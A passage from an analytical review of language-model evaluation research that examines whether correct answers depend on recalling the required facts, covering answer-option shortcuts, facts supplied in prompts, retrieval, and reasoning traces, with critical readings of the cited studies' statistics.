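An earlier study, *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2024), looked for cases in which models answer a complex question well but do poorly on the simpler questions behind it. Its dataset, DepthQA, was built from 91 college-level questions in mathematics and science. GPT-4 Turbo broke these down into 359 questions about procedures, and those into 1,121 questions about basic concepts and facts. GPT-4 Turbo also graded the models' answers from 1 to 5.

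The forward discrepancy measures how much worse a model does on a question than on the simpler ones below it:

forward discrepancy = max(0, (average score on the simpler questions − score on the harder question) / 4)

The backward discrepancy measures the opposite:

backward discrepancy = max(0, (average score on the harder questions − score on the simpler question) / 4)

Dividing by 4, the largest possible difference, keeps both discrepancies between 0 and 1. If a model scores 5 on a complex question and 3 on one of the simpler questions behind it, the backward discrepancy is 0.5. Ko and colleagues included only cases in which the average in the formula was above 4, to exclude those where a model did badly throughout.

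Both discrepancies were smaller in stronger models. The average forward discrepancy fell from 0.176 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 0.053 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the average backward discrepancy fell from 0.134 to 0.044. Backward discrepancies were less common but larger. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, they occurred on 23% of questions and averaged 1.3 points on the five-point scale, while forward discrepancies occurred on 41% and averaged 0.9 points.

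Ko and colleagues suggest that memorization causes some of the backward discrepancies. A model may have learned a standard explanation from its training text without being able to carry out the steps in that explanation. They estimated how memorized each answer was from the least predictable 20% of its tokens, because text that a model has seen in training tends to contain fewer unlikely tokens. They describe this scale inconsistently in one place, but by their definition, backward discrepancies in the larger models were relatively more common among the answers that looked most memorized.

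The examples may simply show that explaining something in words is easier than calculating it. One complex question asks why a certain notation matters in the mathematics of tangles, and the supposedly simpler question asks how to construct a tangle from a number. Two models explained the notation well but got the construction wrong, and they may not have needed the construction to explain the notation. Random grading errors also produce some discrepancy in both directions, because the formulas count positive differences and set negative ones to zero.

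### Right answers with faulty support

Other researchers check the steps a model writes before its answer. In *StepGap*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer 82 multi-step questions with a search tool. An automatic checker then looked for evidence gaps, which are steps that the retrieved text does not support. It found at least one gap in 12 of the 13 correct answers (92%) and in 56 of the 69 wrong answers (81%).

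The checker's flags are weak evidence that the 12 answers were lucky. Human annotators agreed with only 71% of the flags. The checker flagged 59% of all steps, and the questions had 2.2 steps on average, so flagging steps at random at the same rate would have marked at least one step in around 85% of the questions. Even where the retrieved text lacked a fact, the model may have learned it in training.

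Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, to answer questions about a supplied passage. The models learned to write a trace before each answer that named the type of question and quoted the relevant facts. One version of each model was trained on correct traces and another on deliberately wrong ones, but the final answers in the training data were always correct.

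On questions about events that overlap in time, training on wrong traces led to better answers than training on correct ones. Qwen3 got 63.9% right after training on wrong traces and 52.9% after training on correct ones, and Llama got 45.6% and 39.6%. On questions that people had typed into Bing, both models did better with correct traces. On the questions about overlapping events, a larger Llama model did slightly better with correct traces (82.0%) than with wrong ones (79.3%).

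One question was where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was at Haigazian University. The Llama model trained on wrong traces quoted an irrelevant sentence about an air force college but still gave the right answer, the History Museum of Armenia. It had the whole passage in its prompt, so it could have used the right sentence without quoting it. Qwen3, trained on correct traces, quoted the right sentence but named the wrong type of time relation. That trace counts as partly wrong, although it contains everything needed for the answer.

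Bhambri and colleagues also report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems. If this is a share of all problems, it would be low whenever correct traces are rare, so it does not measure how often a correct trace leads to a correct answer. They found no significant relation between correct traces and correct answers, but they tested for one only in the models trained on wrong traces, where it was least likely. The experiment does show that a small model can learn to answer well while writing reasoning that does not support its answer.

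### Guessing and elimination

Answer options give a model more ways to be right without the facts. Suppose a model has the facts for half of the questions and answers all of those correctly. If it got the rest wrong, the correlation between having the facts and being right would be 1. If it guesses blindly on the rest, the correlation is 0.90 with ten options (the most that KnowledgeBerg offers), 0.77 with four and 0.58 with two. Blind guessing alone therefore can't explain a correlation near zero.

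Models can often do better than blind guessing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. The model was right 83% of the time on TruthfulQA v2, a two-option test of common misconceptions. If the model in the example above did that well on the half of the questions for which it lacks the facts, the correlation would fall to 0.30.

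A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly from the options alone may have done so without relying on a superficial cue. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that saw only the options. Some used superficial cues, such as a number that looked unlike the rest, while others recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the question. When models tried to reconstruct questions from ARC, a science test, their reconstructions matched the originals 83% of the time when they then answered correctly and 9% of the time when they answered wrongly.

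How much the options reveal about the correct answer depends on how they are written. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) found that most models beat chance on many tests from the options alone, but that adding "none of the above" brought their scores closer to chance. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found no evidence that the options reveal the answers to the four-option questions in LEXam, a law test, and attributes this to how the options are written.

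Answer options can also make some of the required facts unnecessary. One question in *Omanic*, a test by Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), asks about a political party in the home country of the author of the play *Candida*. The required facts include that Bernard Shaw wrote the play and that he was Irish, but all four options are Irish parties, so a model can answer without either fact. It still has to work out the party's founding year, 1933, and know that Fine Gael was founded that year.

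The size of the effect is clearest when models answer the same questions with and without answer options. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats on 670 calculation problems in atmospheric science. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right answer from four options 94.5% of the time. When it had to compute the answer with a program, it came within 5% of the right value on only 60.0% of the problems.

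The researchers corrected the multiple-choice scores for guessing with the formula (p − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4), where p is the accuracy, and accepted computed answers that were off by up to 20%. The six models still scored 20 to 39 points higher with options than without them. Removing problems with wrong answer keys reduced the gap to 12 to 27 points. In many cases, a model calculated a value that was far off and then chose the nearest option. Part of the weaker models' gap may come from the added difficulty of writing a working program.

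In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave five models 300 school math problems and 300 logic puzzles in several formats, and scored the reasoning separately from the final choice. When the correct answer to a true-or-false math question was "true", Gemma 7B chose correctly 98.3% of the time, but its reasoning was correct only 57.0% of the time. When the correct answer was "false", it chose correctly only 10.0% of the time, so it evidently favored "true".

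GPT-3.5 correctly rejected false answers to 92.7% of the logic puzzles but reasoned correctly on only 53.7%. A model can reject a false answer simply by arriving at a different one, which may also be wrong. A model can also reason correctly and still choose the wrong option. The smallest Llama model reasoned correctly on 47.0% of the math problems with five options but chose the right option on 11.7%.

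### Telling the routes apart

A lucky guess tends to change when the researcher repeats the question or reorders the options. A memorized answer should stay correct in those cases but fail when the numbers in the problem change. A valid method that doesn't use the required facts should pass both tests. Ran and colleagues wrote versions of 346 problems from their own benchmark with different numbers, and accuracy barely changed, so memorized answers probably explain little of the models' success there.

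| Study | Lucky guess | Memorized answer | Valid alternative route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehmann and colleagues | Swapping the names reveals answers that depend on position | Unlikely with random pairs | Hard to tell from a shortcut based on fame |
| Jang and colleagues | Unlikely with numerical answers | Unlikely, since every trial has new numbers | Written reasoning may show it |
| Ko and colleagues | Unlikely with long written answers | Predictable wording is a weak sign | Not tested |
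| Ji and colleagues | Not separated from knowledge gained in training | Not separated from a guess | Not tested |
| Bhambri and colleagues | Not tested | Unlikely if the passage is new to the model | Hard to tell, since the whole passage is available |
| Song and colleagues | Wrong reasoning before a right choice suggests it | Not tested | Human readers may recognize it |

*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) has a separate category for valid alternative routes, which covers correct answers where the model wrote fewer steps than the reference solution and every step was correct. The category identifies such routes only if the model used the steps it wrote, and Lehmann and colleagues' examples show that it may not have. A researcher can test for a particular route by asking the model about the facts that route needs. In the river example, that means asking for the world's longest rivers as well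 as the two lengths.

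## Experiments that put the required facts in the prompt

Selecting questions by what a model knows also changes the mix of questions. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting the required facts in the prompt. The same model then answers each question twice, once from memory and once with the facts provided, so differences between questions or models can't explain the result.

The gain in accuracy is the share of answers corrected minus the share of new errors. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly from memory. With the facts in the prompt, it corrects 30 of its 50 errors but misses 5 questions it had answered correctly, so accuracy rises by 25 points. If the prompt contains every required fact, the remaining errors must have a cause other than missing facts.

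If accuracy rises when the required facts are in the prompt, access to those facts causes some of the correct answers. Coverage may still be a poor predictor of which answers are correct, as in KnowledgeBerg.

### Supplied and remembered facts

A fact can help a model more when it is in the prompt than when the model has only memorized it. One Korean exam question asks how a person with large savings can keep all the money protected. The answer is to divide it among several banks, because deposit insurance has a limit for each institution. A model may state this rule when asked about deposit insurance but fail to recall it when answering the exam question. If the prompt contains the rule, the model doesn't have to work out that the question is about deposit insurance, and the words "for each institution" suggest the solution.

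Some experiments supply hints about the method on purpose. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026), a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved each problem and then wrote a short hint that did not reveal the answer. For questions that depend on knowledge, the hint was mainly a missing fact, but for math problems it described the key strategy. So if a model solves a math problem after seeing the hint, we can't conclude that it had lacked a fact.

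A fact supplied in the prompt can also help a model less than a remembered one, because the model may not use it. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters on questions paired with a passage containing the answer. On questions classed as unknown to it, the largest model gave the exact answer only 14.6% of the time, or about 21% allowing for formatting. In 61% of its failures, the reply had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and in another 24% the model declined to answer.

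*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) found that models failed to use supplied facts whether or not the models already knew them. Some models used every fact correctly and still reached a wrong answer. The gain from supplying facts can therefore be larger or smaller than the gain from teaching a model to recall them.

### Harder questions about the same facts

Kim and colleagues designed their November 2026 study to separate knowledge from its application. They first sorted 7,340 Korean exam questions by how much work it takes to connect the required knowledge to the case. The answer to the simplest questions is the recalled fact itself, such as the number of justices on Korea's Constitutional Court. Other questions explicitly state that a rule's condition holds, such as one asking who decides custody if divorcing parents can't agree.

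The savings question is a single-rule question, in which only one rule could apply and the solver must judge whether the case meets its condition. In a competing-rule question, two or more rules could apply and the solver must decide which one governs the case.

On the existing exams, competing-rule questions were the hardest, but they also required professional knowledge more often than most other types. Kim and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 write new questions that demand more application without requiring new knowledge. GPT-5.5 took an existing question with its answer and listed the facts and rules behind it, including those behind the wrong options, how they relate (such as which rule is an exception to another), and what knowledge to leave out. It then wrote single-rule and competing-rule questions that required only the listed facts and rules.

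The list was needed because 20.4% of the questions in a test batch of 108 written without it required outside knowledge, compared with 1.9% of 108 questions written with it.

GPT-5.5 wrote 1,964 candidate questions and checked each one against eleven criteria. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, also tried each one, and the researchers rejected those it answered correctly. Failed candidates got one revision, after which 623 passed. Human annotators then examined 301 of these and approved 287, including 35 that needed another revision. The final set has 78 single-rule and 209 competing-rule questions.

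One original question describes charcoal hung above fire debris in a closed container and asks what this method of recovering fire accelerants is called. The answer is adsorption, because the vapors stick to the charcoal. The single-rule version mentions only small black granules, so the solver must infer what they do. The competing-rule version adds a hot water bath and droplets inside the lid, which suggest steam distillation, and a vial of solvent, which suggests solvent extraction.

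Eight models answered each question with three different prompts. The first contained only the question and its options. The second added three statements of the required knowledge, and the third also included two to nine statements about how that knowledge applies. GPT-5.4 wrote the statements from the list of facts without seeing the new questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Single rule, closed-book | Single rule, with facts | Competing rules, closed-book | Competing rules, with facts | Competing rules, with facts and application |
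|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.0 | 100.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 | 97.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.3 | 98.7 | 81.8 | 89.5 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.9 | 94.9 | 68.9 | 80.9 | 87.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.1 | 91.0 | 60.3 | 81.3 | 87.6 |
| K-EXAONE | 50.0 | 92.3 | 45.5 | 75.6 | 87.1 |
| A.X K1 | 56.4 | 84.6 | 37.3 | 64.6 | 79.9 |
| Solar Open | 41.0 | 83.3 | 28.2 | 62.7 | 77.0 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 25.6 | 47.4 | 23.4 | 36.8 | 50.7 |

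When given the facts, every model except Aya Expanse scored between 83.3% and 100% on single-rule questions and between 62.7% and 94.3% on competing-rule questions. Aya Expanse was the only model without a reasoning mode, and 15.6% of its replies contained no usable answer.

The other seven models together made 178 errors on single-rule questions when answering from memory and 43 with the facts in the prompt, a 76% reduction. On competing-rule questions, their errors fell 47%, from 597 to 316. Statements about how the rules apply reduced those errors to 187 and raised accuracy for all eight models, by 2.9 to 15.3 points.

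### Facts about how rules apply

A.X K1, a Korean model, answered the fire question correctly only with the extra statements in the competing-rule version. It first chose the headspace method, because the vapor collects in the space above the debris. When the prompt defined all four methods, it switched to solvent extraction, which was also wrong. The competing-rule version added that the method depends on how the accelerant is captured, not where, and that capture on an adsorbent before transfer to a solvent counts as adsorption.

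Kim and colleagues treat the last step as help with application, but the added statement is also a fact about how chemists classify these methods. Someone who didn't know it could define all four methods and still be unable to answer the question. It is therefore one of the required facts, and the prompt with "knowledge" alone left it out. Three short statements may also omit other facts, since the underlying lists had a median of eight entries. Missing facts could therefore explain some of the errors that remained on competing-rule questions.

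The added statement also comes close to giving the answer. GPT-5.4 did not see the new questions, but it worked from a list based on an original question and its correct answer. In the fire example, that answer is the same in all three versions. The application statements may therefore have helped partly by hinting at the answer.

### Errors labeled as application failures

Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 label the closed-book errors of the three Korean models, K-EXAONE, A.X K1 and Solar Open. They compared 30 original questions with the single-rule and competing-rule questions derived from them. All 30 originals state outright that the rule's condition holds.

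| Type of question | Application failures (% of errors) | Knowledge failures (% of errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.3 | 41.8 |
| Competing rules | 76.9 | 14.3 |

On the single-rule questions, application failures made up 60.0% of the errors. The shift suggests that models have more trouble with application when rules compete, as Kim and colleagues intended. But giving the model the facts can still fix an error labeled as an application failure.

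Across the full set of 78 single-rule questions, the three Korean models made 119 errors from memory, and GPT-5.4 labeled 80 of these as application failures. With the facts in the prompt, the models made 31 errors. Even if all 31 were among the original 80, the other 49 disappeared without any statement about application in the prompt. By the same calculation, at least 87 of the 290 application failures on the competing-rule questions disappeared.

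A smaller test on the existing exams supports the same conclusion. When K-EXAONE and Solar Open received the required knowledge, they corrected 91.0% and 84.7% of the errors that GPT-5.4 had attributed to a misremembered fact. They also corrected 75.9% and 78.9% of the errors in which they had stated the right rule but misjudged its scope or conditions. The supplied wording may have drawn the model's attention to a condition it had stated and then overlooked.

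Some of those corrections could be luck, because a model that tries a question again may get it right without help. *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of explanations in chemistry, includes a plain rerun to measure this. On two sets of errors attributed to missing knowledge, models corrected 16.7% and 13.3% when they tried again without help, compared with 70.0% and 65.6% when they received the chemical knowledge.

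In that test, the labels helped predict which errors adding the facts would fix. Most attribution errors, in which a model has the right facts but misjudges which feature is mainly responsible for an effect, remained even after the prompt described both the structures and the relevant chemistry. More facts are unlikely to correct this kind of misjudgment unless they include which feature matters most.

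### Selection of the Korean questions

The accuracy figures are not typical of Korean exams because of how the questions were selected. Kim and colleagues started almost entirely from questions that at least two of the three Korean models had missed, then kept only new questions that GPT-5-nano also missed. The first step probably lowers the Korean models' scores relative to those of the other models. The second step favors questions that expose GPT-5-nano's weaknesses, which other models may not share. GPT-6.1 Sol may also have an advantage, because models from the same developer wrote and checked the questions.

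Most single-rule and competing-rule questions come from different originals, so the difference in accuracy between the two types could be due to subject matter. On the 30 originals with both versions, no model did better on the competing-rule questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% on both types. Only A.X K1 had a statistically significant difference, scoring 51.7% on single-rule questions and 21.7% on competing-rule questions (p = 0.019). With eight models tested, one result at that level is weak evidence.

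These problems matter less for the measured effect of supplying facts, because the researchers compared each model with itself on the same questions and didn't use the eight models' answers to the new questions to choose those questions. The study therefore gives good evidence that missing or unrecalled facts cause many errors, but weaker evidence about how much harder it becomes to apply the facts.

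### Facts extracted from a stronger model's reasoning

Kim and colleagues supplied facts that GPT-5.5 had listed when given a question and its answer. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead extracted facts from what a stronger model wrote while solving the question. They first released this method, called KRUX, in August 2025.

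DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, first answers a science question. It then receives its own written reasoning and extracts "knowledge ingredients" from it. These are general statements of facts, definitions or mechanisms that make sense without the question. The researchers give a smaller model the ingredients followed by the question, and average its results over five random orders of the ingredients.

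The smaller models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Li and colleagues also trained versions of each model to reason at length, using hundreds of thousands of R1's solutions in mathematics, science or both. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, for the original models and the versions trained on both subjects.

| Model | Without R1's ingredients (%) | With R1's ingredients (%) |
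|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 35.3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen, trained to reason | 40.8 | 54.5 |
| Llama, original | 28.1 | 43.6 |
| Llama, trained to reason | 39.4 | 54.7 |

The ingredients raised the original models' accuracy by 11.9 and 15.4 percentage points on GPQA, and by about 9 on LabBench, a test of practical biology. Li and colleagues describe the gains as at least 20%, which is a relative increase. With the ingredients, the original models scored 4.1 to 5.8 points higher on the two tests than the best reasoning versions without them.

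That comparison shows how much the ingredients helped, but only one side benefited from R1's work. When both sides received the ingredients, the models trained to reason did better in 17 of 18 comparisons across three tests. The exception was the Qwen version trained only on mathematics, which scored slightly lower on LabBench.

The gains from reasoning training and from the ingredients were nearly additive on GPQA. Llama's accuracy rose by 11.3 points with reasoning training alone, 15.4 with the ingredients alone, and 26.6 with both, close to the sum of 26.7. For Qwen, the separate gains summed to 17.5 points, and the combined gain was 19.2. But in KnowledgeBerg, the facts added only 2.0 points when the models were not asked to reason and 12.7 when they were. One likely reason for the difference is that even the original models in Li and colleagues' test wrote out some reasoning, so they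 could already use the facts.

### Receiving facts the model already knows

The ingredients may supply facts that the smaller model lacks, or help it recall facts it already has. To test this, Li and colleagues took ingredients from the versions trained only on mathematics, which had learned to reason at length but received no extra science material. They turned these ingredients into quiz questions and tested both the original models and the mathematics-trained ones.

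| Source of the ingredients | Qwen, original (%) | Qwen, mathematics-trained (%) | Llama, original (%) | Llama, mathematics-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 72.3 | 73.0 | 70.9 | 68.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.5 | 81.5 | 74.5 | 74.1 |

The original models knew nearly as many of these facts as the mathematics-trained ones, or slightly more. But on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, the original Qwen model scored 63.7% when given facts from the mathematics-trained version's reasoning, and 59.0% when given facts from its own. Li and colleagues conclude that training on long reasoning helps a model recall relevant facts it already knew.

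This reading is plausible, and it would mean that coverage measured in separate prompts can overstate what a model recalls while solving a problem. But the experiment doesn't prove that the whole gain came from reminding the model of facts it already knew. The original Qwen model missed 17.5% of the quiz questions about the MMLU-Pro ingredients, and the facts it missed may have helped most.

### Hints in the ingredients

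A list of true, general statements can still reveal how to solve a problem. One of the problems requires the solver to calculate how much oxygen 49 grams of potassium chlorate produces and to identify a metal that is amphoteric (reacts with both acids and bases) and abundant in the Earth's crust. Suppose the ingredients include the statement that aluminum has both properties. A model that reads this no longer has to identify the metal, even though the statement doesn't mention the problem. The reaction equation would likewise show which calculation to do first.

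Li and colleagues checked the ingredients from 300 reasoning traces by hand and found none that gave away the answer or referred to details of the question. They also gave each original model the ingredients from its own reasoning. Accuracy on GPQA barely changed, falling from 35.3% to 34.2% for Qwen and rising from 28.1% to 29.1% for Llama. The extraction step itself is therefore unlikely to add useful information.

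R1's ingredients may still contain hints, because a model that gains little from a summary of its own approach could gain a lot from a summary of a better one. To check for this, Li and colleagues included another control that mixes in ingredients from other questions in the same subject. The main comparison still combines new facts, reminders and a stronger solver's selection, so its gains are best read as an upper estimate of what better recall alone would achieve.

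Li and colleagues also tested the effect of more reasoning without supplying facts. They collected 1,260 questions that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini missed with little reasoning but answered correctly with more. Human readers reviewed a sample of the low-reasoning failures and attributed 90% of them to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. This figure doesn't measure how common such failures are, because the researchers chose only questions where more reasoning had worked.

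### Ideal evidence and repeated searches

Real systems usually have to search for the facts. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) compared ideal evidence with an actual search system on 1,186 chemistry questions. Each question requires one to four hops, which are steps from one fact to the next. Eleven models answered under three conditions:

- From memory, the models received only the question.
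- With ideal evidence, they also received the paragraphs from which the question was made, about 750 tokens for a question with four hops.
- With iterative retrieval, they searched a collection of chemistry texts up to five times. After each search, the model wrote a partial answer and either searched again or finished.

Average accuracy was 37.2% from memory, 69.1% with ideal evidence and 80.9% with iterative retrieval. Models did better when they had to find the facts than when they were given all of them from the start, largely because iterative retrieval also makes them write out intermediate steps. GPT-4o's output averaged 10 tokens with ideal evidence and 449 with iterative retrieval.

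The researchers therefore tested three models again with ideal evidence and a request to reason step by step. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Memory | Ideal evidence | Ideal evidence and reasoning | Iterative retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 56.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 37.5 | 68.1 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 39.8 | 73.3 | 83.2 | 86.1 |

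Reasoning closed about 80% of the gap between ideal evidence and iterative retrieval, leaving 3 to 4 points. Astaraki and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to iterative retrieval introducing evidence in stages. Another possible explanation is that each search returns up to ten passages, which can contain helpful information that the ideal paragraphs lack. Showing the model only the ideal paragraphs, one at a time, would distinguish between the two explanations.

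After searching, the models also gave wrong answers to an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory, ranging from 2.7% for the standard Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. Misleading passages could have caused these reversals, but some of the earlier correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

### Three rates for composition failure

Astaraki and colleagues call it a composition failure when the retrieved text contains the correct answer but the model names something else, answers too vaguely or merges several candidates. In one case, the question asked which class of molecules is used with phosphorus compounds. The system retrieved a sentence that listed these compounds alongside the correct answer, N-heterocyclic carbenes, but the model named the phosphorus compounds.

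By this definition, 87.3% of the wrong answers were composition failures. The definition doesn't require evidence for the earlier hops, so the prompt may have contained the answer without the facts needed to identify it as the answer. Under a stricter definition that requires the system to have retrieved evidence for every hop, the figure was 58.6%.

Both figures are shares of the wrong answers, not of the questions with complete evidence. On questions that the models had missed from memory, accuracy was 77.9% when the prompt included evidence for every hop. The corresponding failure rate of 22.1% is the closest equivalent to the failure rate in studies that select questions whose facts a model knows.

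The system failed to retrieve evidence for at least one hop in about 16% of attempts, and accuracy in those attempts was 49.2%. With complete evidence, models failed only 22% of the time. So out of 100 attempts, about 19 of the 84 with complete evidence would end in a wrong answer, as would about 8 of the other 16. By this rough calculation, about 70% of errors would occur with complete evidence. The published figure of 58.6% is lower, possibly because it excludes errors that don't meet the definition of a composition failure.

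The same figures imply a correlation of about 0.24 between having complete evidence and answering correctly. Coverage of the retrieved facts therefore predicted correctness to some extent, unlike Universe F1 in KnowledgeBerg. Question difficulty may explain part of this correlation, since questions whose evidence is hard to find may also be hard to answer.

Some answers also counted as failures because they were imprecise. In one example, the expected answer was "uranium chemistry" and the model wrote "actinide chemistry", the name of the broader field. A language model assigned the labels, and other judges might label such answers differently.

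### Which errors the facts repair

The net reduction in errors makes the designs easier to compare. If accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, errors fall by half, from 60% to 30%.

| Study | Questions and help | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Single rule, facts | 76% |
| Kim and colleagues | Competing rules, facts | 47% |
| Kim and colleagues | Competing rules, facts and application | 69% |
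| Li and colleagues | Graduate science, R1's ingredients, original models | 18–21% |
| Astaraki and colleagues | Chemistry, ideal evidence | 51% |
| Astaraki and colleagues | Chemistry, ideal evidence and reasoning, three models | 68–72% |

Putting the required facts in the prompt fixed most errors when the model had little left to work out and could reason before answering. Single-rule questions require the model to check one condition, while the chemistry questions require it to follow a chain of facts to a name that appears in the text. The model answered many more of the chemistry questions correctly when it wrote out the steps.

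Putting the facts in the prompt corrected fewer errors when the model also had to choose between rules or do difficult reasoning. Errors fell least on the graduate science questions, perhaps partly because the models were small and R1's reasoning didn't always contain the right facts. Yu and colleagues' test with made-up facts would be a useful comparison, but its published counts are inconsistent.

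The type of question matters less for the strongest models. With the facts in the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol made no errors on the 78 single-rule questions and 12 on the 209 competing-rule questions. It had made only 16 errors on the competing-rule questions when answering from memory, so there were few errors for the added facts to correct.

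## Studies in which recalling the facts goes with answering correctly

KnowledgeBerg found a near-zero correlation, but in several other studies, attempts or models with better recall also gave more correct answers. These studies differ in whether they show association, prediction or causation. An association means that recall and correct answers tend to occur together, possibly because both are easier on familiar topics. Recall predicts correctness if measuring it improves forecasts of which answers will be right. Recall is a cause if changing what a model recalls, while keeping the model and question the same, changes the answer.

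### Related facts and extra computation

In March 2026, Gekhman and colleagues reported that written reasoning helps models even with questions that require no working out, such as who wrote a book. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with reasoning on or off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a test of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills templates such as "Who is [X] married to?" with different names. Each model attempted every question 100 times in each mode.

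On both tests, all three models were more likely to get at least one right answer when they used reasoning. About 10% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need several steps or some reasoning, but reasoning did not appear to help more on these than on the others. The models therefore seemed to use reasoning mainly to recall facts.

Reasoning could help a model recall facts in two ways. Each token the model writes gives it more computation before it answers, regardless of the token's content. The model may also state related facts that make the answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues tested these explanations separately on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

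To test the effect of extra computation alone, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model then answered as if it had written this filler itself. The table gives its accuracy on a single attempt.

| Test | No reasoning (%) | Filler (%) | Full reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7 | 55.4 | 56.9 |

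The comparison is approximate because the last column leaves out 25 questions from the first test and 39 from the second. Still, filler produced at least three-quarters of the gain from reasoning.

A model might also do better because its developer trained it mostly with reasoning on. The researchers therefore included a control with only one copy of the phrase. The full-length filler led to better results than the single copy, so the extra computation itself helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, results improved only up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined.

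No amount of filler matched real reasoning over many attempts, so the content must matter too. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts stated in each piece of reasoning and removed any that repeated the question or linked the question to the correct answer or the model's own answer. They then gave the model the remaining facts, either in place of its reasoning or in the prompt with reasoning off. In both cases, the facts helped considerably more than filler of similar length. On EntityQuestions, the facts worked as well as the full reasoning when they replaced it.

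In one example, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth and gave the model the rest of the list with reasoning off. It again named Birendra. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

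This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the text but kept the model and question the same. However, it concerns related facts rather than required ones. When a question needs only one fact, that fact is the answer, and the experiment shows that recalling related facts can help a model recall it. Asking for the required fact separately may therefore understate what the model can recall after writing about the topic.

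### False facts in the reasoning

The facts a model recalls in its reasoning can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each extracted fact with a search engine. They called a reasoning trace (the reasoning text from one attempt) clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. They excluded traces that contained no facts or any fact the checker could not confirm as true or false.

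On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. If the two kinds of trace were equally common, these gaps would correspond to correlations of about 0.16 and 0.39.

Differences in question difficulty could produce such gaps even if false facts didn't cause wrong answers, because a model is likely to get both the facts and the answer wrong on an obscure topic. The invented example below has 100 attempts at each of two questions.

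| Question | Clean traces | Correct answers | Hallucinated traces | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Hard | 10 | 2 (20%) | 90 | 18 (20%) |
| Both together | 100 | 74 (74%) | 100 | 26 (26%) |

False facts make no difference on either question, but combining the two questions produces a 48-point gap between clean and hallucinated traces, because most clean traces come from the easy question and most hallucinated ones from the hard question. Comparing traces within one question removes this effect, because the difficulty is then the same for every attempt.

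Gekhman and colleagues made this comparison for questions with at least 10 clean and 10 hallucinated traces, excluding questions the model always or never answered correctly. They plotted each question's accuracy in hallucinated traces against its accuracy in clean ones and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If the line passes through zero, a slope of 0.84 means a question with 50% accuracy in clean traces has 42% accuracy in hallucinated ones.

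They conclude that false facts go with wrong answers even at equal difficulty. However, chance variation in the clean accuracy also pushes the slope below 1. Suppose that false facts have no effect and that the questions' true accuracies are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With n clean traces per question, the expected slope is

n / (n + 2)

This is 0.83 with 10 traces and 0.96 with 50. Since some questions may have had only 10 clean traces, the slopes alone are weak evidence. The average difference in accuracy within questions would not have this problem.

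A second analysis comes close to that average. For each question, the researchers calculated how often the model would be right if it used only certain traces, then averaged the results over the questions.

| Traces used | SimpleQA-Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Those that state facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3 | 59.8 |

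Preferring traces with only correct facts raised accuracy by 3.4 and 2.9 points. About half or more of this gain came from requiring any facts at all, and excluding false ones added 1.1 and 1.4 points. If half of the fact-stating traces on every question contained a false fact, the traces without one would be only 2 or 3 points more accurate than the traces with one. The averages include questions that the model always or never gets right, where the choice of trace makes no difference. Even so, differences between questions probably explain much of the original gaps of 15 and 39 points.

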